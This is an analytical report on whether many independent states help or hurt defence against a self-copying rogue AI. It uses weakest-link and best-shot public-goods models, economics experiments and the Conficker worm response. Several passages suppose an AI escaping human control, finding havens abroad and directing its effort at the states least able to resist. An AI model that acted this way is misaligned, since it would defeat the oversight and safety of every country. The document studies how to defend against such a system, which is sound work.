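# Weakest-link and best-shot defence against rogue AI: whether many independent states help or hurt

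## The two rules, and what the number of states does under each

Economists use the terms weakest-link and best-shot for two ways in which separate efforts combine into one shared result. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort sets the result for everyone, as when the lowest stretch of a sea wall determines whether the land behind it floods. Under the best-shot rule, the largest effort sets the result, as when one country deflects an asteroid and every country escapes. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. For defence against a rogue AI, the two rules lead to opposite conclusions about whether the world is safer with many independent states or with few.

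Suppose that such a system can copy itself across borders. It might survive for as long as one country remains a haven, a place where it can keep running because the authorities cannot or will not stop it. Each further state is then one more possible haven. But it might also be that a single capable state, one able to develop a countermeasure or to strike without anyone's help, can remove the system everywhere. Each further state is then one more chance of rescue. (A countermeasure is anything that contains, disables or removes a rogue AI after it has appeared.)

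Protection of this kind is a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, defines a public good as one that is available to all and that one party can use without reducing its availability to others. Fish in the ocean do not qualify, because a fish that one fleet lands is gone for the rest, and neither does a satellite network whose owner can shut out people who do not pay. Removing a rogue AI from the world's computers meets both conditions, because the state that does it cannot withhold the benefit from its neighbours, and their safety does not reduce its own. Each party is tempted to leave the work of providing a public good to others, and the strength of that temptation depends on how their contributions combine.

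### Three aggregation rules

The textbook approach, called the summation rule, adds up individual contributions to get the shared level. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the usual example, since a tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same whoever avoids emitting it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two alternatives to summation. He called the formula that turns individual contributions into the shared level a "social composition function". Other economists call it an "aggregation technology", and this report uses "aggregation rule" for both.

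For the weakest-link rule the formula is

X = min xᵢ

where xᵢ is the contribution of member i and X the amount that the whole community enjoys. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, restated it in a short correction that repaired one diagram and left the formula alone. His own illustration was a low-lying island called Anarchia, which Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells. Each islander builds a dyke along his own piece of the shore, and when the sea rises it comes in over the lowest one. If three dykes stand three metres high and a fourth stands one metre high, everybody has one metre of protection. Raising the three tall dykes to four metres achieves nothing, while one more metre on the short dyke doubles the protection of the whole island. Brooks lists other examples from the literature, among them a convoy that sails at the speed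 of its slowest ship and a chain bridge for which each member of the community forges one link.

The best-shot rule replaces the minimum with the maximum:

X = max xᵢ

The best-shot rule suits cases where any single success benefits everybody. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), a short article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, uses asteroid defence as its example, because one successful interception protects the whole planet and a second adds nothing.

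Adding a member to a group can never raise the smallest contribution, so under the weakest-link rule a newcomer either makes no difference or makes things worse. Under the best-shot rule, the outcome depends on the largest contribution, which a newcomer can raise but not lower. The size of the effect depends on how much the members differ. If contributions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the smallest of n contributions averages 1/(n + 1) and the largest averages n/(n + 1). These averages are both 0.5 with one member, 0.2 and 0.8 with four, and 0.05 and 0.95 with nineteen.

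Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley, applied the rules to computer security in 2004. His paper *System Reliability and Free Riding* considers systems whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators, and illustrates three cases with a city under siege. The city may have one wall whose strength depends on the total labour put into it, a wall of uneven height that the enemy will cross at the lowest point, or several walls of which only the highest counts. Varian found that adding agents makes a system more reliable when total effort or the best shot matters, and less reliable when the weakest link matters. His agents differ in how burdensome they find effort, and the one who finds it most burdensome sets the level of a weakest-link system. The more agents there are, the greater that agent's burden is likely to be. If all agents are identical, a weakest-link system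 of a hundred is exactly as reliable as a system of two. In Varian's model, then, adding agents to a weakest-link system does harm only because it brings in differences between them.

In a March 2025 paper, Blomquist and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions apply the same three categories to AI safety. They class the joint development of safety standards as an "aggregate effort", which needs broad participation because developers may otherwise move to countries with lighter rules. They class basic safety capabilities and monitoring as "weakest link" efforts, needed in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, because unsafe development in one place can endanger everyone, much as a disease can. They class breakthroughs, for instance in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified),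 as "single best-shot" efforts, and recommend concentrating resources on them while making sure that the results can spread worldwide.

The discussion is three short paragraphs long, contains no arithmetic and deals mainly with prevention. Applying the rules to an AI system that is already loose goes a step further, but the step seems natural, and Blomquist and colleagues include uncontrolled AI systems among the borderless risks they consider.

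### From levels to chances

A state's contribution to stopping a rogue AI is less like the height of a dyke than like a yes or a no: either the system finds somewhere to run on its territory or it does not. So let a contribution be 1 if the state holds and 0 if it fails. The minimum is then 1 only if every state holds. If each of n states holds with chance p, and their failures are independent of each other, the chance that all hold is

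p^n

Treat countermeasures in the same way, with 1 for a shot that lands and 0 for a miss. The maximum is 1 if at least one lands. If each state's shot succeeds with chance q, all n miss with chance (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p = 0.95 and q = 0.2. Almost every state then keeps its own AI under control, but any given state's countermeasure will probably fail.

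| Number of states | All hold | At least one shot lands | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.35 |

The second and third columns give the two pure rules. If every state must hold and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, a defence that depends on twenty states is more likely to fail than not. To keep the joint chance at 0.95, each of the twenty would need a chance of about 0.997. If one success is enough, twenty states would have a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, even if q were only 0.05.

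The gains from adding states under the best-shot rule also shrink faster than the losses under the weakest-link rule. Under the best-shot rule, the first state adds 0.2 to the chance of success, the tenth adds about 0.03 and the twentieth about 0.003. Under the weakest-link rule, each new state removes a twentieth of the remaining chance of success, so the twentieth still lowers it by nearly 0.02.

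### When both rules operate

Real defence would probably involve both rules, and there are two simple ways to join them.

In the first, either line of defence is enough. The AI fails to establish itself because every state holds, or it does establish itself somewhere and a countermeasure then removes it. Defence fails only if at least one state gives way and every shot misses, so the chance of success is

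1 − (1 − p^n)(1 − q)^n

With one state this is 0.96. It falls to about 0.92 at four states, passes its starting value again at eleven, and reaches 0.99 at twenty. It falls at first because going from one state to two almost doubles the chance that some state gives way, from 0.05 to about 0.10, but cuts the chance that every shot misses only from 0.80 to 0.64. As more states are added, the chance of a lapse grows by a smaller proportion each time, while each new shot still cuts the chance that every shot misses by a fifth. On these figures, four or five states is the worst number to have, and a large number is slightly better than one.

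In the second, defence needs both. Somebody has to find the cure and everybody has to apply it, as with a software patch that one firm writes and every owner of a vulnerable machine must install. The chance of success is

p^n × (1 − (1 − q)^n)

It starts at 0.19, peaks at about 0.55 with eight states (seven do almost as well) and then falls to 0.35 at twenty. Adding states helps at first because somebody has to find the cure, but later additions mostly create more places where somebody may fail to use it.

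The position of the peak depends on the values of p and q. If p is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the peak moves to fourteen states and the chance there rises to about 0.83. If p is below about 0.56, with q still at 0.2, every added state lowers the chance. For any p below 1, the chance goes to zero as n grows.

The second combination may be the more common one, and the proposals of Blomquist and colleagues include it without stating the formula. They classify breakthroughs as best-shot but add that the solutions must be distributable worldwide. If a solution protects people only where their own government adopts it, discovery follows the best-shot rule but adoption follows the weakest-link rule. A countermeasure is purely best-shot only if it works even in countries that do nothing.

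### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The claim that twenty states give a 99 per cent chance that one shot lands depends on a hidden assumption: that the twentieth state brings its own ability with it. Skilled people, computing power and intelligence about the AI may instead be in limited supply, so that more states means a smaller share for each. Let the whole pool be k, let each of n states have k/n, and let a state's chance of missing be

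1 − q = e^(−k/n)

which amounts to saying that every extra unit of effort cuts the chance of missing by the same proportion. All n states then miss with chance (e^(−k/n))^n = e^(−k). The n has dropped out. If the pool is such that one state holding all of it has a 20 per cent chance, ten states sharing it have about 2.2 per cent each and, between them, 20 per cent again. Dividing capability adds no chance of success.

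If either line of defence is enough but the states share a fixed pool of firepower, the combined chance of success falls from 0.96 with one state to about 0.49 with twenty, because adding states adds links that can fail without adding firepower.

The exponential form is a middle case. If a countermeasure needs some minimum concentration of talent or computing power, dividing the pool may leave no state with enough, and then a single well-equipped state does better. If the difficulty is that nobody knows which method will work, separate teams trying different methods may do better than one large team that commits to a wrong idea. A further state therefore contributes an independent approach, if it has one, and any resources that would not otherwise have gone to the problem.

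A similar argument applies to the links, and here it favours having many states. Suppose the danger of a lapse grows with the number of data centres, or with territory, and adding states only divides the same total among more governments. Each state then has less to watch and a better chance of holding, say p = e^(−h/n), and the chance that all hold is e^(−h) however many there are. On this view p^n exaggerates the harm of adding states, because it assumes a small state is as likely to fail as a large one. The remaining harm comes from differences between governments, as in Varian's model. If nineteen states each hold with chance 0.99 and a twentieth holds with chance 0.5, the chance that all hold is 0.41, compared with 0.82 if the twentieth were like the others.

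States differ in capability even more than in diligence, but the formulas above gave every state both a link and a shot. Most countries could plausibly host a rogue AI but could not plausibly destroy one. Suppose only three of twenty states can. The chance that at least one shot lands is then 0.49, compared with 0.99 in the table. The chance of success is about 0.67 if either line of defence is enough, and about 0.17 if both are needed. In both cases, adding another state that cannot shoot always lowers the chance of success.

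Independence is the other large assumption. Shots may share a cause of failure: all the countermeasures might rely on the same method, or on the same communications networks, which the AI has disabled. If such a cause is present with chance c, and defeats every shot when it is, the chance that at least one lands becomes

(1 − c)(1 − (1 − q)^n)

which can never exceed 1 − c. With c = 0.25, twenty states have a 74 per cent chance where independence gave them 99, and two hundred could do no better than 75.

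The cap can also reverse the conclusion that a large number of states is better than one when either line of defence is enough. As n grows, it becomes almost certain that some state has failed, so success depends on the shots alone and its probability approaches 1 − c. With a single state, the probability is still about 0.96, so a shared cause of failure with a chance of a little over 4 per cent is enough to make a very large number of states worse than one. The chance could plausibly be that high, because little is known about countermeasures that nobody has used, and this makes the 0.99 in the bottom row of the table the least trustworthy figure.

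Shared causes of failure raise the chance of success under the weakest-link rule, whereas they lower it under the best-shot rule. If states fail for the same reason, for example because all of them run the same vulnerable software, they tend to fail together, so each additional state adds less risk. In the extreme case all of them hold or none does, and the chance that all hold stays at 0.95 for any number of states. Suppose instead that 3 percentage points of each state's 5 per cent chance of failing come from a common cause. The chance that twenty states all hold is then about 0.64, compared with 0.36 when their failures are independent.

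The formulas treat p as a fixed property of a state, but a rogue AI could affect it. Varian's paper includes a model with an attacker, in which the chance that the system survives depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The side with the lower cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain prevails. If that is the defender, the attacker gives up; otherwise, the defender has to make the maximum effort while the attacker keeps attacking. A rogue AI that can choose where to apply its effort would target the states with the least to gain from resisting or the highest cost of doing so, and their p would then be lower than any average measured when no AI was attacking.

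Brooks's objection to the island example is more fundamental than these, because it concerns whether the weakest-link rule applies at all. A nervous islander can build a dyke around his entire plot, including the inland side, and stay dry whatever his neighbour does. Brooks works this out for a square island divided between two people. If they cooperate, they need to build four side lengths of dyke. If the nervous one encloses his own half, he builds three, and his neighbour, who can use the inland wall, builds two. Separate protection therefore takes five side lengths instead of four, but it works, and the two can have different levels of safety.

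For a rogue AI, the weakest-link rule likewise depends on whether a state can protect itself while the system runs in another country's data centres. If defended networks and border controls can protect it, a haven abroad makes that protection more expensive but doesn't defeat it, and a low p^n implies something milder than failure for every state. If a single surviving copy can do harm anywhere, no state can protect itself on its own and the strict rule applies again. The best-shot formula also leaves out the possibility that a state acting alone strikes by mistake, since it treats every shot as harmless.

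### Rules between the extremes

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that neither pure rule is common among the problems that countries face together, and they describe milder versions. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution has the most influence on the result, the second smallest has somewhat less, and so on. With a better-shot good, the order is reversed. They class protection against computer viruses in a network, the eradication of pests and the enforcement of treaties as weaker-link goods. Their better-shot examples include vaccine development, since the second-best polio vaccine was still worth having, and neutralising agents against pollutants, which are about the closest example on their list to a countermeasure.

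In their numerical example, one country has contributed one unit and another has contributed none. With the weaker-link good, a further unit raises the benefit by 2 if the idle country supplies it and by 1 if the active country does, which is a reason to help the idle country. With the better-shot good, a further unit raises the benefit by 2 if the idle country supplies it and by 3 if the active country does, which is a reason to support the active country.

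Hirshleifer's note of 1985 contains a formula for the weaker-link side. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wᵢxᵢ

This is the summation rule if every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule if the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Weights that decline gradually fall between the two. Suppose the weights are 1, ½ and ¼, and two states contribute 2 and 4. The shared level is 2 + 2 = 4. If a third state joins and contributes nothing, it ranks first and moves the other two to smaller weights, so the level falls to 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Under the strict weakest-link rule, the level would have fallen from 2 to 0, and under summation it would have stayed at 6.

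Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a single formula that covers the whole range:

G = (Σ βⱼgⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here gⱼ is a contribution, βⱼ its weight and G the shared level, and ρ determines the rule. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smallest contribution, and as ρ rises towards infinity it approaches the largest. Contributions of 1 and 4, each with a weight of one half, give 2.5 at ρ = 1, 1.6 at ρ = −1 and about 2.9 at ρ = 2, and the limits are 1 and 4.

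Under the milder weakest-link rules, the defence can absorb some failures. Suppose that twenty states each hold with chance 0.95. If the defence survives one lapse, perhaps because the other states can contain a system with a single refuge, its chance of success is 0.74, compared with 0.36 under the strict rule. If it survives two lapses, the chance is 0.92. Raising every state's chance of holding to 0.97, with no lapse allowed, would raise the chance of success only to 0.54. The milder best-shot rule lowers the chance of success instead. If removing the AI takes two successful countermeasures rather than one, the chance that five states manage it falls from 0.67 to 0.26, though with twenty states it is still 0.93.

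## Laboratory games: who contributes under each rule

A state's chance of keeping a rogue AI out, or of destroying one, depends partly on how hard its government tries, which depends on what it expects other governments to do. Economists study this dependence with game theory and experiments in which students contribute small sums to a shared pot. Their main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own.

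### Weakest-link: the problem is trust

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2. Each state's payoff falls by 1 for each unit of its own effort and rises by 2 for each unit of the smaller of the two efforts. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B chooses 0 | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −2 |
| A chooses 1 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
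| A chooses 2 | −2, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B chooses 1, A does best to choose 1 as well. A second unit would lower A's payoff by 1 without adding protection, and dropping to 0 would save 1 but lose 2. The same reasoning holds at every level, so there are three equilibria, with both states choosing 0, both choosing 1 or both choosing 2. Free riding, or benefiting from others' effort without contributing, doesn't help here, because a state that cuts its effort also cuts its own protection. Both states would prefer that they both choose 2. But a state that chooses 2 while its partner chooses 0 ends up with −2, so a cautious government might settle for 0.

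Caution becomes more tempting as the group grows. With the same payoffs, suppose every other member will choose either 0 or 2. Choosing 2 then pays 2 if all the others do the same and −2 otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they all choose 2 is above one half. With one partner, a state needs to be more than 50 per cent confident in that partner. With nine others it must be about 93 per cent confident in each, and with nineteen about 96 per cent. Adding a state therefore makes cooperation harder even if it is as diligent as the rest. In Varian's model a hundred identical agents are as reliable as two, but only if both groups settle on the same equilibrium.

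### Best-shot: the problem is waiting

The payoffs for the best-shot case come from an experiment. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, let two players each contribute anything from nothing to $6.50. David Levine sets out the sums in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a book on how economic theory fares in the laboratory. A player whose partner gives nothing does best to give $3.28, which brings each of them $3.70 and leaves the giver 42 cents ahead. If the partner has given anything at all, the best reply is to give nothing. Reduced to the two choices that matter, in dollars, the game looks like this:

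| | B gives nothing | B gives 3.28 |
|---|---|---|
| A gives nothing | 0, 0 | 3.70, 0.42 |
| A gives 3.28 | 0.42, 3.70 | 0.42, 0.42 |

In each of the two equilibria, one player contributes for both, and each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other contributes. Arce and Sandler call this the "curse of symmetry", a phrase from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, because the players are alike and nothing about them settles who should contribute.

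If the two cannot settle it, each may leave the matter to chance. Giving yields 42 cents for certain, and withholding yields $3.70 multiplied by the chance that the other gives. The two are equal when that chance is about 11 per cent, and if both players give with that probability, nobody gives 79 per cent of the time. In general, if acting costs C, one success is worth B to everybody, and n players are in this position, the chance that nobody acts is

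(C/B)^(n/(n − 1))

With the laboratory payoffs, the probability that nobody acts rises from 0.79 for two players to 0.87 for ten, and approaches 0.89 as the group grows. So when everyone can act and nobody knows whose job it is, each added member makes a rescue slightly less likely. Counting each state as one more independent shot gives the opposite result because it assumes every state will act.

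Waiting for others to contribute can also undermine defence under the weaker-link rule, a milder version of weakest-link. Arce and Sandler describe a weaker-link game in which the first unit is worth 3 to each of two countries and costs 2 to supply. A matching unit from the other country adds only 1 to the benefit and also costs 2, so the other country does not match. Each country would rather the other supplied the unit, as under best-shot. When Arce and Sandler make returns diminish less, the matching equilibria reappear, but equilibria in which one country free-rides remain.

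### Experiments with pairs and with large groups

Harrison and Hirshleifer ran their games under summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules, expecting free riding to be least under weakest-link and greatest under best-shot. When players took turns, the results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules. Taking turns removes both difficulties described above. Under weakest-link, if A moves first and chooses 2, B can see it, and B's best reply is 2. Under best-shot, the first player can safely contribute nothing, because the second player's best reply is then to contribute. When players instead submitted sealed bids at the same time, they got only part of the way towards what the theory recommends.

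Their best-shot players swapped roles between games, so they could work out that their opponents had the same payoffs as themselves. Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, tested how much that knowledge mattered. They kept every player in one role for ten games and told some players, but not others, that their opponents faced the same payoffs. In the last eight games, no informed first mover contributed anything. When players were uninformed, most games still ended with one player paying $3.28 and the other nothing, but the first mover was the one who paid in more than half of those games. Levine points out that a first mover who always pays never finds out that the other player would have paid instead.

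The informed second movers accepted a very unequal result, earning 42 cents while the first movers earned $3.70. People sometimes reject such splits. In a bargaining experiment that Levine also describes, one player proposed how to divide ten dollars and the other could accept or leave both with nothing. Three players were offered $3 or less, and two of them refused. A capable state might likewise refuse, out of resentment, to rescue countries that had done nothing, but the best-shot players showed no sign of such resentment.

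Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt recount that Hirshleifer had argued people would contribute efficiently under the weakest-link rule because nobody can free-ride, and that experiments with pairs supported him. Larger groups did worse in the best-known test, reported in Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a whole number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more when the group's lowest number was higher, and each player lost money for every step their own number was above it. The game has seven equilibria, and all the players preferred the one at 7. Yet within a few rounds the lowest number in every large group had fallen to 1, and it stayed there. When the same researchers had people play repeatedly with one fixed partner, most pairs climbed to 7.

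In a pair, a player who loses money by choosing 7 at least shows the partner that a better outcome is possible, and the partner can bring it about alone by also choosing 7. In a group of fifteen, no single player can raise the minimum once two others are at the bottom, so a player who keeps choosing high numbers loses money and achieves nothing. Two governments could plausibly repair a lapse in the same way as a pair of players, but twenty might well need more than goodwill.

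### Ten players and an unknown threshold

Nobody knows how much monitoring it would take to keep a rogue AI out of a country. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. They recruited 580 students in Vienna, put them in groups of ten and gave each player 20 tokens. Each player's first ten tokens cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the rest cost 50 cents each. Every token contributed returned 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15.

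Under the weakest-link rule, each player had to give at least the threshold amount, while under summation the group's total had to reach ten times that amount. Some groups knew the threshold exactly, at 15 tokens each or 150 in all. Others knew only that it would be drawn at random from a narrow range (14 to 16, or 140 to 160) or a wide one (10 to 20, or 100 to 200). Before contributing, each player announced a non-binding pledge and proposed a total for the group. The table gives the average chance that a group reached its threshold.

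| Threshold | Weakest-link | Summation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 90% | 60% |
| Narrow range | 46% | 74% |
| Wide range | 15% | 50% |

Standard theory predicted the opposite, that cooperation would be easier under weakest-link than under summation. Under summation with the wide range, one more token raised the chance of success by about 1 per cent, so a token that cost its giver 50 cents returned only about 20, and the only equilibrium was to give nothing. Under weakest-link, one more token from the lowest giver raised the chance by an eleventh, worth about €1.36, and cooperation at any level from 10 to 20 was an equilibrium. Cooperation still failed. Average contributions hardly changed between the known and the unknown threshold, but a few players gave too little. In the wide-range treatment 5 per cent of players gave nothing. At that rate, about 40 per cent of randomly drawn groups of ten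 would include at least one such player, and in fact 40 per cent of the groups were certain to fail because somebody had given less than 10.

The students had first played a round without pledges and without learning the result. In that round, groups with a known threshold reached it 30 per cent of the time under either rule, and weakest-link groups facing the wide range did so 2 per cent of the time. Pledges tripled the weakest-link success rate when the threshold was known, but raised it only from 2 to 15 per cent with the wide range. With a known threshold, 77 per cent of weakest-link players gave exactly what they had pledged, against 51 per cent with the wide range. If the same holds for governments, a vague promise to supervise AI adequately would do much less than a promise to meet a stated standard, even if every government meant it.

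These results call for caution because each treatment had only eight to ten groups and the summation results conflict with earlier work. Barrett and Dannenberg, whose design Carlsson and colleagues adapted, had found that uncertainty cut the success rate under summation from 80 per cent to 7. Barrett and Dannenberg's players gave about half of what they had pledged. They had also played five practice rounds and may have learned how little pledges were worth, though Carlsson and colleagues say they cannot be sure this explains the difference. Even if uncertainty does harm under weakest-link, it may do no more harm there than under summation.

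### Helping the weakest, and agreeing

Every player in Vienna had the same tokens and costs. States differ, and under the weakest-link rule this gives strong states a selfish reason to help weak ones. Suppose each unit of the common minimum is worth 2 to each of ten states, and a unit of effort costs nine of them 1 and the tenth 2.5. The tenth would lose 0.5 on each unit, so it contributes nothing and nobody is protected. A payment of slightly more than 0.5 per unit would make contributing worthwhile for it. Each of the nine would gain 1 per unit before paying, so any one of them could cover the whole payment and still gain. Split equally among the nine, it would cost each about 0.06 per unit.

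But any one of the nine donors could pay, so each may wait for another to do it, as under the best-shot rule. A further state could be a tenth donor or a second recipient. One strong state acting alone can just about pay for two weak ones of this kind, and a third would require donors to pool their money.

The form of the help also matters, because an unconditional gift of cash leaves the tenth state's effort as expensive as before, and the state would sensibly spend the money on something else. The donors must either pay per unit of effort or supply the effort themselves, for instance by sending equipment and trained staff. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) is about the choice between giving in kind and transferring money, and Carlsson and colleagues cite it for the point that unequal players may need some such transfer even when the threshold is known.

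In Barbieri and Malueg's *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (2019), each player knows only their own cost of effort, yet everybody benefits when one player's costs are likely to be lower, so helping one member can be worthwhile. Transferring technology and allowing free, non-binding talk can both bring substantial gains, but transfers may be futile if the distribution of costs is irregular in a technical sense, and talk may be useless if the available messages are too crude. Making the players more alike can sometimes lower their payoffs in the same model, which qualifies the view that differences between members make a weakest-link group fragile.

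The weakest-link rule makes formal agreements easy to keep when the members are alike. If every state expects the others to choose 2, no state gains by cheating, so a treaty only has to single out one equilibrium and make everybody confident in it. When states are unequal, each has a level beyond which further effort isn't worthwhile. A treaty without payments cannot hold the least willing member above that level, so it achieves no more than good coordination would without it. A treaty with payments can achieve more. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) covers treaties of this kind. Carlsson and colleagues cite this paper, among others, when warning that successful coordination is far from guaranteed.

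Under the best-shot rule, an agreement has to specify who acts. Arce and Sandler suggest that an alliance or treaty body could do this by sending each member a signal about what to do. If a coin toss decided who paid in the two-player game above, each player would expect to earn $2.06, compared with 42 cents if each decided independently at random. The player chosen to pay would have no reason to refuse, since refusing would leave them with nothing instead of 42 cents.

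### From students to states

The most obvious difference is the stakes. Students in these games risked a few dollars or euros, while a government facing a rogue AI might risk everything it has. In theory, higher stakes make both problems smaller. If protection were worth a hundred times its cost, a state in a weakest-link group of twenty would need to be only about 78 per cent confident that each of the others would contribute, compared with 96 per cent under the earlier payoffs. Under best-shot, the chance that all twenty wait for somebody else would be about 0.8 per cent. With two states it would be 0.01 per cent, so adding states still makes it more likely that nobody acts.

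All of this depends on how high governments believe the stakes are. A government that thinks the alarm is exaggerated will behave like a player with a low payoff. Defence might also be expensive if it means closing data centres that the economy depends on.

In the laboratory a contribution of $3.28 always worked, but a countermeasure may fail, so states have less reason to wait for others to act. If each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, as before, and costs a state one twentieth of what rescue is worth to it, the seventh attempt adds just over 0.05 to the chance of rescue and is worth making, but the eighth is not. Only seven states would try, whether there were ten or two hundred, and the chance of rescue would be 0.79. With twenty attempts it would be 0.99. Adding capable states beyond the seventh would therefore not raise the chance of rescue unless their attempts cost less or were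 more likely to work.

Taking turns worked well in the experiments because the second player could see what the first had done. A government can probably tell whether another has launched a large operation against a rogue AI, but it can't easily tell whether another is properly inspecting its data centres. Weakest-link efforts by states may therefore resemble sealed bids, the format in which players did worse. Unlike the students in Vienna, however, states can pay or punish a reluctant member.

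## Three computer worms: Conficker, WannaCry and Welchia

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, usually without the owners doing anything. Worms are the nearest historical parallel to a rogue AI that spreads by itself, because they need nobody's consent and borders don't slow them. Defenders have also had to fight them with reluctant partners in dozens of countries. Accounts of the three worms don't use the economists' terms, so the choice of rule in each case is an inference from what happened.

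### Conficker: 250 names a day

In October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent patch for a flaw in Windows. Four weeks later Conficker began to spread among machines whose owners had not installed the patch. A monitoring network run by SRI International, an American research institute, recorded about 3,000 infection attempts an hour on the afternoon of 20 November, and 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning. Within weeks the worm was on millions of computers.

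An infected machine mostly sat idle until it received instructions. To find them, it calculated a new list of 250 domain names (addresses such as example.com) every day and tried to connect to them. The worm's author could run the same calculation, register one of the names and leave instructions there. As Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) point out in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, the worm's author needed only one name, while the defenders had to block all of them every day. Blocking the names was therefore a strict weakest-link problem, with each name as a link.

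Lone defenders had already found this hard to sustain. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye registered the names that Srizbi, another network of infected machines, would use, before its owners could. FireEye ran short of money after about two weeks, and the owners took back control. Against Conficker, a firm called Support Intelligence was registering about 500 names a day at its own expense, and in January 2009 it asked ICANN for financial help. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates the internet's system of names, but separate organisations called registries each manage one ending, such as .com or .fr, and can block names under it.

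The Conficker Working Group grew out of a meeting in Atlanta in early February. It brought together Microsoft, ICANN, security researchers and the three companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 members, describes how researchers calculated the lists in advance, registries blocked or registered the names, and ICANN waived its fees. China's registry agreed faster than the members had expected, once a public holiday was over. By 12 February the group had registered every name for the next ten days.

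Within weeks the author had produced a new version of the worm, which most researchers call C and Microsoft calls D. From 1 April it would calculate 50,000 domain names a day. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), these names used 110 domain endings, up from eight. Most of the endings belonged to countries, and the group had less than three weeks to enlist their registries.

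### The registries that lagged

ICANN could only ask national registries to block names. Most of them have no formal relationship with it and follow their own countries' laws, SecurityWeek notes. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's own account, records that some would not block names without a court order. Because the list of names changed every day, waiting even one day for a judge could spoil the response. Some of ICANN's contact details were wrong or led to people with no authority to act. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it, and a few replied that blocking names as requested would break domestic rules, though neither history names these registries.

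Ritchie (2009), who represented Canada's registry on a panel of registries in Sydney that June, listed what the registries had lacked, which was a channel for outreach, a mechanism for blocking, spare resources and policies. This suggests that many of the laggards were more unprepared than unwilling. The vast majority of registries cooperated, and nearly all of those agreed to continue until the end of 2009, but some later withdrew because of the cost or doubts about the law.

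The Rendon Group reports that on 1 April the defenders blocked all the names, which is hard to reconcile with the refusals it describes elsewhere. Ziegast (2011), in *conficker.[ccTLD]*, a set of slides from an organisation that helped run the defence, claims only "some success" against version C and adds the rule "Without 100% success -> fail".

### Did one gap matter?

Earlier, on 10 and 17 March, the group had failed by mistake to register two of the older version's domain names (another passage in the Rendon Group's history says three), and infected machines fetched version C from them. At 250 names a day, the group had by then dealt with more than 8,000 names since mid-February, so it had got at least 99.9 per cent of them right. Nearly a million computers moved to version C, but the missed names do not account for all of them, because some had moved by 5 March. Several million machines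 stayed on the older versions.

Such a good record was not good enough because the chance of blocking every name is p^n. If the defenders block each name with chance 0.9999, their chance of blocking all 250 is 0.975 on a given day but only 0.47 over a month. With 50,000 names, the chance of blocking them all on a single day is below 0.01.

A single missed name mattered less with version C, because each machine tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names. If the machines chose at random, one missed name would have let the worm's author reach about one machine in a hundred that day. But a refusal by a single registry could have undone the work of the other 109. Spread evenly over 110 endings, the 50,000 names come to about 450 for each, and an author able to register all the names under one ending would have reached about 99 per cent of the machines within a day.

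Each country that the worm's author added to the list was therefore one more that had to act for the defence to hold. The Rendon Group notes that national registries were far harder for the researchers to coordinate. The first section's arithmetic took the number of states as given, but an attacker that can choose where to operate can raise the number of governments that must act.

Machines with version C could also pass updates directly to one another. In the second week of April, the worm's author used this route to install a program that sent spam and another that sold fake antivirus software. The update would have gone through even if every registry had blocked every domain name. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy.

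Another part of the work followed the best-shot rule. Nobody could block a name until somebody had taken the worm apart and worked out how it calculated the list. SRI published an analysis on 4 February, before any of its staff had joined the group, and the whole group used it. At the end of March, researchers in the Honeynet Project, a volunteer security organisation, found a way to recognise infected machines over a network, and widely used scanning tools soon included it. In this part of the work, each additional independent team added another chance of success. Together, the two parts match the first section's formula for a defence that needs both.

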